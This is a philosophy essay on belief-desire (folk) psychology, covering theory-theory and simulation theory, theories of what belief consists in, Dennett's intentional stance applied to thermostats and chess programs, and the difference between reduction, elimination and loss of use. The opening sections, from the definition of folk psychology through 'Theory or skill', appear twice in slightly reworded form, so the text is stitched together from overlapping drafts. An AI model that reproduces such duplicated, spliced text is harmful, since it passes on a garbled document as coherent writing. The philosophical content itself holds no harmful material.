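# Whether belief-and-desire psychology can be eliminated, and whether it applies to artificial agents

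## What belief-and-desire psychology is and what it is used for

Belief-desire psychology is the everyday practice of explaining, predicting and justifying behaviour by appeal to beliefs, desires, intentions and reasons. Philosophers also call it folk psychology or intentional psychology. People use it when they guess what a driver at a junction will do, and courts use it when they ask whether a defendant meant to cause harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists moral, legal, educational and clinical practices among those that seem to depend on it.

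Some philosophers, most famously Paul Churchland, have argued that this familiar practice is a bad theory of the mind and that there are no such things as beliefs. Others accept that beliefs exist but doubt that science, or some very different future kind of agent, would have any use for the concept. People also now describe machines, half seriously, as wanting and believing things. These disputes depend on what the practice is and what a belief would have to be.

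### The parts of an ordinary explanation

Anna looks out of the window and takes an umbrella as she leaves the house. We would ordinarily explain this by saying that she thought it was going to rain and didn't want to get wet. This explanation credits her with a belief, that it is going to rain, and a desire, to stay dry. It also relies on an unstated generalisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives in roughly this form: if someone wants X and believes that doing Y is the best way to get X, then, barring certain conditions, that person will tend to do Y. The qualification is needed because Anna may forget the umbrella or find that her brother has taken it.

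The belief and the desire also give Anna a reason to take the umbrella, because they make taking it sensible given how she sees the situation. A hiccup has causes inside Anna too, but she doesn't hiccup for a reason.

Beliefs and desires are what philosophers call propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. The proposition an attitude is directed at is its content. If Anna believes that it will rain, a farmer hopes that it will and a bride fears that it will, their attitudes differ but have the same content. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. A belief need not involve any conscious thought at the time, so Anna believes that umbrellas keep off rain even while she is asleep.

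Beliefs and desires differ in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) calls direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, so if Anna believes it will rain and the day stays dry, her belief is wrong. If she wants to stay dry and gets soaked, her desire is unsatisfied, but she made no mistake in having it.

Both states are about something, in this case the weather and Anna's clothes. Philosophers call this property intentionality, though the term has no special connection to doing things on purpose. Intentionality is puzzling because a state can be about something that doesn't exist. A child can want a unicorn for her birthday, and her wish differs from a wish for a dragon, although neither animal exists. Ordinary physical relations don't work like that, since nobody can kick a ball that doesn't exist. This is one reason philosophers who doubt the reality of beliefs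 often focus on their intentionality.

### Why one belief predicts nothing

Anna's belief that it will rain can lead to different behaviour depending on what else she believes and wants. She might leave her umbrella in the stand because she thinks it leaks or because she enjoys walking in the rain, or take a coat instead because she thinks the wind will turn the umbrella inside out. Different beliefs can also lead to the same behaviour. Anna might expect a cloudless day and still take the umbrella because she promised to return it to a friend.

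This dependence of each attitude on the others is called holism. It explains how a few concepts can cover so much behaviour, since beliefs and desires combine without limit. It also makes single attributions hard to refute. If Anna walks out without an umbrella, an observer can drop the claim that she expected rain, or keep it and suppose that she likes getting wet, and would need more evidence about her to decide between the two. Holism also prevents us from defining the belief that it will rain as a tendency to carry umbrellas. The objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief traces back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957, is that any such definition must add "if she also believes this and wants that", which brings back the notions it was meant to replace.

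### Four jobs

Of the uses of belief-and-desire psychology, philosophers discuss prediction most. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) illustrates it with a phone call. An observer hears Mrs Gardner say on the phone that her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and should pick up a bottle of wine. The observer can predict that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. Predicting this from physics alone would require calculating the car's path through every junction on the way. Predictions based on beliefs and desires are usually coarse. One may be confident about which side a politician will take in a speech, but nobody can predict her exact words. In chess, a typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and a player who assumes that her opponent wants to win can ignore the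 rest.

To explain what caused a past action, we have to identify which reasons moved the person to act, and a list of considerations in favour of the act doesn't settle that. Suppose Anna took an umbrella when she wanted to stay dry and had also promised to return it. She had two reasons for taking it, but perhaps only one of them moved her, and a causal explanation has to identify which.

People also use belief-and-desire psychology for justification and criticism, which differ from prediction and causal explanation. If Anna expected rain because of a horoscope, we could still predict that she would take the umbrella and explain why she did just as well as before, but a friend could criticize her belief as a poor one. When people attribute beliefs, they hold one another to standards, so a false or groundless belief is defective in a way that a physical object such as a cloud cannot be.

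Finally, people use belief-and-desire psychology to coordinate with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes that there are none at home but some at the shop. A friend who knows this can explain why he went out and predict where he is going, and she can also meet him there or use his absence to prepare a surprise party. People also coordinate through promises and plans. If Anna tells Ben that she will bring an umbrella big enough for two, Ben leaves his at home. Her promise helps him predict what she will do, but it also gives him a claim on her and gives her a new reason to act as she said she would. Philosophers who call themselves pluralists about folk psychology emphasize that people regulate their own conduct so that others can rely on it. They also point out that people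 often learn each other's reasons by being told them, rather than having to infer them.

Because belief-and-desire psychology has several uses, something that replaces it for one may not replace it for the others. A brain scanner that forecast Anna's movements better than any neighbour could would replace it for prediction. But the scanner would not show whether she had good grounds for expecting rain, and nobody could use it to make a promise to Ben.

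### Theory or skill

According to the view known as theory-theory, people do all this by using a theory. Beliefs and desires are unobserved causes of behaviour, much as electrons are unobserved causes of tracks in a cloud chamber, and people infer them with the help of generalisations like the one about X and Y. Wilfrid Sellars introduced an early version of this idea in 1956 with a story about a mythical ancestor called Jones, who lived among people with no notion of inner thoughts. To explain what his neighbours did, Jones proposed that they had thoughts, which he modelled on spoken sentences. Theory-theorists disagree about where the theory comes from. Some think evolution supplied a special-purpose mechanism for it, while others think each child works it out from evidence, as a scientist would. On the second account, children add the idea of a false belief at around the age of four.

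The rival view is simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced separately in 1986. On this view, a chess player predicts her opponent's next move by imagining herself in the opponent's position, with the opponent's goals, and deciding what she would do. She then expects her opponent to make the same decision. She doesn't need to know any laws or general facts about psychology, because she uses her own mind as a model. Many now prefer a mixture of the two views.

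Evidence from child development hasn't settled the matter, but it counts against the idea that the whole competence develops in the same way everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on theory-theory reports studies of more than 500 preschool children in the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany, 80% of whom understood that people can hold different beliefs before they understood that someone can be ignorant of a fact. Chinese and Iranian children learned the two in the opposite order.

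The dispute matters because the usual argument for eliminating beliefs starts from theory-theory. If belief-and-desire psychology is a theory, it can be false, and if it is false enough, the things it names may not exist. Simulation theory treats it as a skill, which can be unreliable but not false, so simulation theory may seem to block this argument.

I don't think the rescue works, and neither does the *Eliminative Materialism* entry.

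## What belief-and-desire psychology is and what it is used for

Belief-desire psychology is the everyday practice of explaining, predicting and justifying behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires, intentions and reasons. Philosophers also call it folk psychology or intentional psychology. People use it when they guess what the driver at a junction is about to do, and courts use it when they ask whether a defendant meant to cause harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists moral, legal, educational and clinical practices among those that seem to depend on it.

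Belief-and-desire psychology is a very familiar practice, but some philosophers, most famously Paul Churchland, have argued that it is a bad theory of the mind and that beliefs do not exist. Others accept that beliefs exist but doubt that science, or some very different future agent, would have any use for the concept. People now also describe machines, half seriously, as wanting and believing things. These disputes depend on what the practice consists of and what something would have to be like to count as a belief.

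### The parts of an ordinary explanation

Anna takes an umbrella as she leaves the house. We would ordinarily explain this by saying that she thought it was going to rain and didn't want to get wet. This explanation credits her with a belief, that it is going to rain, and a desire, to stay dry. It also relies on an unstated generalisation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives in roughly this form: if someone wants X and believes that doing Y is the best way to get X, then, barring certain conditions, that person will tend to do Y. The qualification is needed because Anna may forget the umbrella or find that her brother has taken it.

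The belief and the desire also give Anna a reason to take the umbrella, since they make taking it sensible given how she sees the situation. A hiccup has causes inside Anna too, but she doesn't hiccup for a reason.

Beliefs and desires are what philosophers call propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. The proposition an attitude is directed at is called its content. If Anna believes that it will rain, a farmer hopes that it will and a bride fears that it will, their attitudes differ but have the same content. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. People can believe something without consciously thinking about it at the time, as Anna believes that umbrellas keep off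 rain even while she is asleep.

Beliefs and desires differ in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) calls direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world. Suppose Anna believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it doesn't rain, her belief was wrong. If she gets soaked, her desire goes unsatisfied, but she made no mistake in having it.

Both states are about something, in this case the weather and Anna's clothes. Philosophers call this property intentionality, though it has nothing special to do with doing things on purpose. Intentionality is puzzling because a state can be about something that doesn't exist. A child can want a unicorn, and her wish differs from a wish for a dragon, although neither animal exists. Ordinary physical relations don't work like that, since nobody can kick a ball that doesn't exist. Philosophers who doubt that beliefs are real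 often focus their criticism on intentionality.

### Why one belief predicts nothing

The same belief can lead to different behaviour, depending on what else a person believes and wants. If Anna believes it will rain but thinks her umbrella leaks, or enjoys walking in the rain, she leaves the umbrella in the stand. If she thinks the wind will turn it inside out, she takes a coat instead. Different beliefs can also lead to the same behaviour. Even if she expects a cloudless day, Anna might take the umbrella because she promised to return it to a friend.

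Philosophers call this dependence of each attitude on the others holism. It helps a few concepts cover a great deal of behaviour, because beliefs and desires can combine in so many ways. It also makes single attributions hard to refute. If Anna walks out without an umbrella, an observer can drop the claim that she expected rain, or keep it and suppose that she likes getting wet. Only more evidence about Anna will settle which is right. Holism also rules out defining the belief that it will rain as a tendency to carry umbrellas, because any such definition must add "if she also believes this and wants that", which brings back the notions it was meant to replace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief traces this objection back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957.

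### Four jobs

Philosophers discuss prediction more than any other use of belief-and-desire psychology. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) illustrates it with a phone call. An observer hears Mrs Gardner ask the caller, who is coming home within the hour with the boss, to pick up a bottle of wine. The observer can now predict that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. Predicting this from physics alone would require calculating the car's path through every junction on the way. Predictions from beliefs and desires are usually coarse. One may be confident about which side a politician will take in a speech, but nobody can predict her exact words. In chess, a typical position allows a great many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen make any sense, and a player who assumes that her opponent wants to win can mostly ignore the rest.

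A causal explanation of a past action must do more than list the considerations in favour of the act. It must identify which of them moved the agent. Suppose Anna wanted to stay dry and had also promised to return the umbrella. She had two reasons for taking it, but perhaps only one moved her. If so, explaining why she took it requires saying which one.

Justifying and criticizing beliefs is different from predicting and explaining actions. If Anna expected rain because of a horoscope, her belief predicts and causally explains her taking the umbrella as well as a well-founded belief would, but a friend could still tell her it was a poor one. People hold one another to standards when they attribute beliefs, and a groundless belief falls short of those standards even if it turns out to be true.

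People also use belief-and-desire psychology to coordinate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), Steve wants a banana and believes that there are none at home but some at the shop. A friend who knows this can explain why he went out and predict where he is heading, and she can also meet him there or use his absence to prepare a surprise party. People can also plan around promises. If Anna promises Ben that she will bring an umbrella big enough for two, he can leave his at home. Her promise gives him a claim on her as well as a basis for predicting what she will do, and it gives her a new reason to bring the umbrella. Philosophers who call themselves pluralists about folk psychology stress that people use it to justify and regulate their conduct as well as to forecast it.

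Because these jobs differ, something could replace the practice in one of them but not in the others. If a brain scanner forecast Anna's movements better than any neighbour could, it would take over the job of prediction. But it would not show whether she had good grounds for expecting rain, and its forecasts would not serve as promises to Ben.

### Theory or skill

According to theory-theory, people attribute beliefs and desires to one another by using a theory. On this view, beliefs and desires are unobserved causes of behaviour, much as electrons are unobserved causes of tracks in a cloud chamber, and people infer them using generalisations like the one about X and Y. Wilfrid Sellars laid the basis for this view in 1956 with a story about a mythical man called Jones, who lived among people with no notion of inner thoughts. Jones posited thoughts, modelled on spoken sentences, to explain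 what his neighbours did. Theory-theorists disagree about where the theory comes from. Some think evolution supplied a special-purpose mechanism for it. Others think each child works it out from evidence, as a scientist would, and typically adds the idea of a false belief at around the age of four.

The rival view is simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed in separate articles in 1986. On this view, a chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move imagines herself in the opponent's position, decides what to do given the opponent's beliefs and goals, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She doesn't need laws of psychology or a store of facts about how people think, because she can use her own mind as a model. Some theory-theorists now favour a mixture of the two views.

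Studies of children haven't settled the matter, but they count against the idea that the competence develops the same way everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on theory-theory reports work with more than 500 preschool children in the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany. Of these, 80% learned that people can hold different beliefs before they learned that someone can be ignorant of a fact. Chinese and Iranian children learned those two things in the opposite order.

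The dispute matters because the usual argument for eliminating beliefs assumes theory-theory. If belief-and-desire psychology is a theory, it can be false, and if it is false enough, the things it names may not exist. Simulation theory treats it as a skill, which can be unreliable but not false, so simulation theory can seem to protect belief from elimination.

The rescue doesn't work as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on eliminative materialism points out that the argument for elimination needs only a weaker assumption: that people have concepts of mental states, and that these concepts assign certain properties to the states. A chess player who simulates her opponent still ends up attributing to the opponent a state that has a content and affects the opponent's next move. If nothing in the opponent has such properties, the attribution is false, however the player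 arrived at it. The encyclopedia article *Folk Psychology* describes a related distinction that Stephen Stich and Ian Ravenscroft drew in 1994. "Folk psychology" can name a theory implicit in everyday talk about the mind, whether or not speakers consult a theory in their heads. What people commit themselves to when they say that Anna believes something therefore matters more than whether they use a theory to reach that conclusion.

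### What having a belief consists in

Representationalists think the commitment is heavy. They hold that a belief is an inner state that carries content and plays the right causal role. In Jerry Fodor's version, these states are sentences in a "language of thought". Anna believes that it will rain if her brain contains a sentence with that meaning and uses it as a belief, to draw conclusions and to choose means to her ends. Fodor's main evidence is that thoughts seem to have parts that can be rearranged. Anyone who can think that Anna lent Ben an umbrella can also think that Ben lent Anna one. Other representationalists prefer inner maps to inner sentences. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once, much as a person's beliefs often shift together. However, it is hard to see how one map could hold two contradictory beliefs.

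Fred Dretske starts from something simpler, the job of keeping track of the surroundings. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them into deeper water, away from oxygen that would poison them. Dretske would say that the magnets represent the direction of safe water, but not that the bacteria have beliefs. In his view, having beliefs requires an integrated set of such representational systems, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regards how rich that set must be as a question of terminology.

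Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and reason as if it were true. On their view, a person's inner machinery matters only for the dispositions it produces. The *Belief* entry describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what is inside his head, yet it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Older versions of this view have trouble with holism, because what a belief disposes someone to do depends on their other beliefs and desires. They also have trouble with beliefs that people hide. A Muscovite in 1937 might believe that Stalin's purges were wrong and take care never to show it. Recent dispositionalists such as Eric Schwitzgebel therefore include private dispositions, like the disposition to feel surprise or to draw a conclusion silently,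 and mention other beliefs and desires when they describe a belief's dispositions. As a result, they no longer explain belief in purely non-mental terms. Schwitzgebel claims that his account can handle people who half believe something and that representationalism can't. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that his changes don't solve the older view's problems.

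Interpretivists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable as having them. Alex Byrne's *Interpretivism* makes this precise by imagining an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being who starts with no information about what the subject thinks. On this account, it is a priori that x believes that p if and only if the interpreter, once suitably informed, would be disposed to attribute that belief to x. This doesn't reduce belief to anything else, because the interpreter has beliefs of her own. Byrne finds the view in both Dennett and Donald Davidson. Davidson's interpreter has much less evidence to work from than an ordinary onlooker does.

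Dennett's interpreter adopts what he calls the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting what something will do. It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out in the same way which desires it ought to have.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

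For the second step, Dennett's rule of thumb is to assume that the agent believes all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the agent had good reason to trust. For the third step, he starts with the desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other strategies. Taking the physical stance means predicting a thing's behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Taking the design stance means ignoring the material and assuming that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery inside. This method fails if the clock breaks, as in Dennett's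 example of a clock pumped full of liquid helium, and one then has to go back to physics. The intentional stance is most useful when even the design is too complicated to follow.

One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on everything, even a lectern. Dennett replies that a lectern doesn't qualify as a believer. We could say that it stays where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but everyone already knew it would stay put, so the attribution adds no predictive power. Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Martians who could calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street would never need to mention beliefs, so perhaps brokers are believers only to observers with limited minds. Dennett answers that these Martians would miss something real. A broker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of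 fingers and vocal cords, and someone who saw only the particles wouldn't see that the market responds to all these movements in about the same way.

Dennett distinguishes this claim from Fodor's. He thinks it is beyond doubt that human behaviour has a pattern we can see from the intentional stance. He treats whether brains contain a matching pattern of inner sentences as an empirical question, and he considers the case for it respectable but not overwhelming.

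### A thermostat and a chess program

A thermostat switches the boiler on when the room gets cold. Dennett, "going along with the gag", grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But the same device with different connections could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little in its inner states is about heat. He then imagines adding an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. As the device gains these, it gets harder to find anything else that its states could be about. He thinks real belief doesn't suddenly arrive at any point in this process.

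Dretske's standard is stricter. The thermostat has a part whose function is to indicate temperature, but a lone indicator that learns nothing is in the same position as the bacterium's magnet. A dispositionalist finds only one disposition in the thermostat, whereas a person who thinks the room is cold has dozens, such as dispositions to complain, put on a jumper or conclude that someone left a window open. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds another test. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so "it wants food and does what it thinks will provide it" unifies them as nothing else does. The thermostat does badly on this test because one mechanism explains every time it closes the switch.

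The accounts differ over what would show that a chess program has beliefs and desires. Its opponent can't follow the code in the middle of a game, but she can predict that the program won't take her knight by assuming that it knows it would then lose its rook and doesn't want to. Such predictions work, and for Dennett there is nothing further to find out. A representationalist will also want to look at the program's inner workings. If it keeps a record of where each piece stands and consults it before every move, that record is at least a candidate for an inner state with content and the right sort of influence. Dretske would also ask how the program came to play as it does, since a program that improved by playing has learned something and one written entirely by hand hasn't.

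Suppose a chess program regularly brings its queen out early, and its opponents say it thinks it should. The programmers find no such rule in the code, only a way of scoring positions that happens to produce early queen moves. A representationalist of Fodor's kind should conclude that the program has no such belief, even if the description is useful. An interpretivist can still attribute the belief, because the attribution was based on the pattern of play, which hasn't changed. A dispositionalist will point out that the program acts as if it should bring its queen out early, but can't sincerely say so or feel surprised when the move goes badly. The dispositionalist will then have to decide how many of the usual dispositions can be missing before the word "belief" stops applying.

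## Reduction, elimination and loss of use

The programmers who found no rule about early queen moves could say that the program has no belief about its queen. They could also say that its way of scoring positions is the belief, or that the question doesn't matter as long as opponents find the description useful. People have faced similar choices about what to do with an old way of talking whenever a better account came along. Philosophers have called several of the outcomes "elimination", and an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

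### Light and demons

People talked about light long before anyone knew of electromagnetic radiation, and much of what they thought about it was wrong or incomplete. When physicists developed a better theory, they identified light with one form of that radiation, and nobody concluded that light had never existed. In the mid-1970s the philosopher Steven Savitt called such changes ontologically conservative, meaning that the new theory keeps the things the old one was about, though it may describe them very differently.

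People once explained bizarre behaviour by saying that a demon had taken hold of someone, and doctors now explain it by schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome and other disorders. Nothing in the modern explanations resembles a malevolent spirit with supernatural powers, so doctors concluded that there are no demons, rather than that demons are really something else. Savitt called this kind of change ontologically radical, and it is what ontological elimination means. Someone who proposes the ontological elimination of beliefs expects us to conclude that there are no beliefs either.

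The two cases are easy to tell apart, but a rule would help with harder ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on eliminative materialism takes one from David Lewis, who treated everyday platitudes about a mental state as something like a job description. For belief, the job includes arising from perception, combining with desires to produce action, and being about something. If some state of the brain does roughly this job, the word "belief" refers to that state. If nothing comes close, there are no beliefs. "Roughly" is imprecise, and many scientific changes have fallen between the two extremes, with only parts of the old theory surviving. Philosophers who expect the same for beliefs and desires call their view revisionary materialism.

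The difference between reduction and elimination also affects how we now judge what people said before the change. A woman in 1400 who said that light from her candle reached the far wall was right, even if her ideas about light were odd, but she was wrong if she said that a demon had made her neighbour shout. Suppose a court finds that a defendant believed his gun was unloaded. If beliefs turn out to be like light, the court may well have been right, and neuroscientists can learn more about that belief. If they turn out to be like demons, no finding that someone believed something has ever been true.

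### Quine's doubt

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that there was a real difference between reducing mental states to bodily states and eliminating them. In *Word and Object* (1960) he suggested that words for bodily states would prove more useful than words for mental ones. "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" he asked. He then considered whether a physicalist, who holds that everything is physical, repudiates pain and anger in favour of bodily states or identifies them with bodily states. He refused to choose, and called the distinction between an "eliminative" and an "explicative" physicalism unreal.

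To explicate a notion is to replace it with a clearer one that serves the same purpose. Tümkaya (2026) explains in *Method Before Ontology* that Quine was extending an idea from mathematics. Mathematicians need ordered pairs, in which (1, 2) differs from (2, 1), and they can define each pair as a certain set. We can say that ordered pairs are these sets, or that we can use the sets and do without ordered pairs. The theorems are the same either way, so it is hard to see what the disagreement would be about. Quine thought there was likewise no real difference between identifying pain with a state of the nerves and replacing it with one.

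His doubt had awkward consequences for later philosophers. Some of them claimed both that only brain states exist, not mental states, and that mental states exist and are brain states. Richard Rorty did this in 1965 with what he called the "disappearance form" of the identity theory. He compared sensations to demons, which don't exist. He also compared giving up talk of sensations to replacing talk of tables with talk of clouds of molecules, which would be so inconvenient that only a fanatic would insist on it. But tables do exist, and learning that they consist of molecules is no reason to deny that.

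If a sensation is a brain process, and the brain process exists, then the sensation exists too, so identifying the two does not eliminate the sensation. William Lycan and George Pappas made this objection in "What Is Eliminative Materialism?" (1972). According to Tartaglia, in *Did Rorty's Pragmatism Have Foundations?*, they found it startling that everyone had assumed Rorty's theory to be consistent. They argued that it had to turn into one of two older theories. Either words for sensations denote brain processes, as J. J. C. Smart thought, or they denote nothing, as Paul Feyerabend thought. Only the second view eliminates sensations. Savitt's distinction between conservative and radical change then gave philosophers a general way to describe this difference.

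Tümkaya disputes the history in William Ramsey's encyclopedia entry, which presents this episode as a confusion that later philosophers cleared up. On his reading, Quine and Rorty saw the distinction but denied that it mattered. Rorty held that we say "there are no demons" but "tables are clouds of molecules" because we react differently to the two changes, and that the changes themselves don't differ in any deep way. In principle, someone could deny that there are tables.

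Tümkaya is probably right about Quine, who stated the question clearly before he rejected it, but Quine may still have been wrong to dismiss the distinction. The woman with the candle was right about the light and wrong about the demon, and this doesn't seem to depend on how attached we are to either word. Quine could reply that when we decide whether her words were true, we are choosing how to translate them. This reply has force in some cases, and *Eliminating episodic memory?* describes one in current science. Researchers once thought of episodic memory as a system that preserves information and gives people first-hand knowledge of their own past. Many now think that the system involved represents events more generally, including future ones, and that it may not have evolved for remembering at all. One researcher can say that this broader system is what episodic memory was all along, while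 another says that episodic memory, as people used to understand it, doesn't exist. They may agree about everything else, so Quine's suspicion seems fair here, but it doesn't follow that we are equally free in how we translate "demon".

Readers still disagree about whether Quine denied that mental states exist or identified them with bodily states. *The mind-body problem and Quine's repudiation theory* (2001) takes him to have denied that mental entities exist. In *Mental States are like Diseases*, Verhaegh draws on Quine's 1980 lectures and finds him identifying each mental state with a state of the body. In those lectures Quine compared mental states to diseases, which doctors can often diagnose from their symptoms before anyone has found the germ. Some supposed diseases, such as "the vapors", turned out to have no single cause and not to be diseases. Quine expected some supposed mental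 states to turn out not to be genuine states for the same reason. He was therefore willing to distinguish mental terms that pick out a genuine state from those that don't, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that it doesn't matter whether we deny mental states or identify them with bodily ones.

### Dropping a word and dropping a category

Doctors stopped diagnosing "consumption" because they now call the disease tuberculosis, not because they discovered that nobody had ever had it. Likewise, if future scientists stop using the word "belief", that alone won't show that they no longer think beliefs exist.

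Botanists do without the category of weeds as well as the word. Whether a plant is a weed depends on what somebody wants to grow, and weeds belong to many unrelated botanical kinds, so a botanist can't learn much about them as a group. Yet a gardener who complains that her path is full of weeds may be right. Scientific elimination means dropping a category from science because it sorts things badly, while accepting that its members exist. Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, similarly distinguish eliminating an entity from eliminating a way of talking, which they call discourse eliminativism.

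Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that psychologists should treat emotion in roughly this way. He thought the everyday category lumps together three kinds of state. Some emotions, such as basic forms of fear and anger, are automatic responses with an evolutionary history, which he called affect programs. Others, such as jealousy and shame, are less automatic and depend more on what a person thinks. He classed a third group as social constructions shaped by cultural conditioning. Griffiths accepted that people feel afraid, but he argued that very different mechanisms almost certainly produce these three kinds of state, so a discovery about one kind gives psychologists little reason to expect the same of the others.

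Edouard Machery made a similar case in 2008 about concepts, the mental items people use to sort things into kinds. Psychologists have found evidence that people store at least three sorts of information for this purpose. A person's knowledge of dogs may include a prototype, which summarises what dogs are typically like; exemplars, which are memories of particular dogs; and a small theory of why dogs behave as they do. Machery thought psychologists would do better to stop talking about concepts and study prototypes, exemplars and theories under their own names.

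These arguments rely on a disputed standard for what makes a category good enough for science. Memory and inference also include very different things, and few psychologists want to give up those categories. Someone who wants to drop a category therefore has to show more than that its members differ. They have to show that keeping it does harm, for example by leading researchers to misunderstand each other.

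Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, objects to calling proposals like these eliminativism. He calls them "kind dissolution", since they break up a kind without denying that the states in it are real. He also finds it ironic that people who complain about lumping different things together give their own view the same label as the denial of beliefs. Tümkaya replies that these proposals are just what the early eliminativists had in mind. He argues that they were mainly concerned with how to revise or retire psychological categories when science challenges them, and that any claim about what exists came afterwards. Tümkaya may be right about the origin of the name, but anyone asking whether Anna really believes that it will rain still needs Ramsey's distinction, because dissolving the category of belief would leave that question open.

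### Keeping the talk without the things

Ancient astronomers thought that the stars and planets were fixed to crystal spheres turning around the Earth. No such spheres exist, but a navigator who knows this can still find her position by calculating as though the stars all lay on one sphere with the Earth at its centre, which makes the sums easier.

Her attitude is a form of instrumentalism. An instrumentalist about some supposed things denies that they exist but recommends that we go on talking about them because the talk is convenient. The encyclopedia entry points out that this is the exact converse of scientific elimination, whose supporters accept that the things exist but recommend that scientists stop talking about them. Griffiths takes this latter position on emotions in psychology. Whether something exists and whether it is worth talking about are separate questions, and both positions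 appeal to practical advantages only to answer the second.

Mental fictionalists such as Adam Toon (2023) take a related view of belief. They treat saying that someone believes something as a kind of make-believe that picks out patterns in the person's behaviour, like saying that someone has a broken heart or that a footballer is on fire. Science can't refute such remarks, because nobody means them literally. But people do seem to mean it literally when they say that someone believes something. A court would think it absurd if a defence lawyer argued that her client couldn't have acted on the alleged beliefs because beliefs never cause anything. Pretending also seems to require a mind that can represent things as other than they are. Toon tries to avoid this problem by explaining pretence as a social practice with its own norms, but it is hard to see how behaviour alone could distinguish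 pretending from meaning what one says.

### When a vocabulary stops being useful

A vocabulary can also fall out of use without anyone finding anything wrong with it. Before pocket calculators, engineers multiplied large numbers by adding their logarithms, and they had names for the two parts of a logarithm. The common logarithm of 200 is about 2.301, so its characteristic is 2 and its mantissa is .301. Engineers looked up the mantissa in a printed table and worked out the characteristic themselves. The logarithm of 200 still has both parts, and every true statement engineers made about them is still true, but an engineer with a calculator doesn't need to mention them.

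Roden, in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, calls this kind of loss instrumental elimination when a group of agents gives up talk of beliefs and desires because it no longer helps them predict or understand anything. He stresses that they wouldn't be giving it up because of any logical or ontological fault. Scientific elimination is different because it concerns how scientists should classify things. People could go on using the word "belief" in everyday life long after psychologists had given it up, just as gardeners still use the word "weed" even though it isn't a botanical category.

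Whether a vocabulary is useful depends on the person, the task and the time. The word "weed" helps a gardener but is of little help to a botanist. Talk of mantissas was useful to an engineer in 1950, and would be useful now to one who had log tables but no calculator. The same person can also need a vocabulary for one task and not for another, as with the scanner that could predict what Anna would do but couldn't make a promise to Ben. Existence can change over time, as it did when dodos died out, but it doesn't vary with the person or the task. If there are no demons, then there are none for an exorcist either, even if talk of demons is useful in his work.

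A vocabulary's usefulness is also independent of whether it is reducible. A vocabulary is reducible if laws or definitions let us derive statements made in it from a more basic description, or translate them into one. All four combinations of useful or not and reducible or not are possible, although one of the examples below is hypothetical.

| | Still useful | No longer useful |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible | "Light", for a photographer | "Mantissa", for an engineer with a calculator |
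| Irreducible | Belief-and-desire talk, for people today, in Quine's later view | Belief-and-desire talk, for the self-rewriting agents that Roden imagines |

Photographers still talk about light after learning that it is electromagnetic radiation, and the reduction helps explain why their talk works so well. Reducing beliefs to brain states would therefore not make the word "belief" pointless. But a reduction does not guarantee that a vocabulary will stay in use, as the example of the mantissa shows.

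Quine's later view shows that people can depend on a vocabulary that they can't reduce. He thought that each thought about Vienna is a bodily state, but doubted that anyone could find one physical mechanism that is present when, and only when, someone is thinking about Vienna. Verhaegh quotes him as calling mental predicates "indispensable both to the social sciences and to our everyday dealings". Even teaching a child to talk seems to require them. When Martha teaches Tom to say "It's raining", she has to encourage him when he notices the rain, so she has to keep track of what he perceives. Quine nevertheless thought that mental terms had no place in an account of the ultimate structure of reality. These views are consistent because giving such an account is a different task from bringing up a child.

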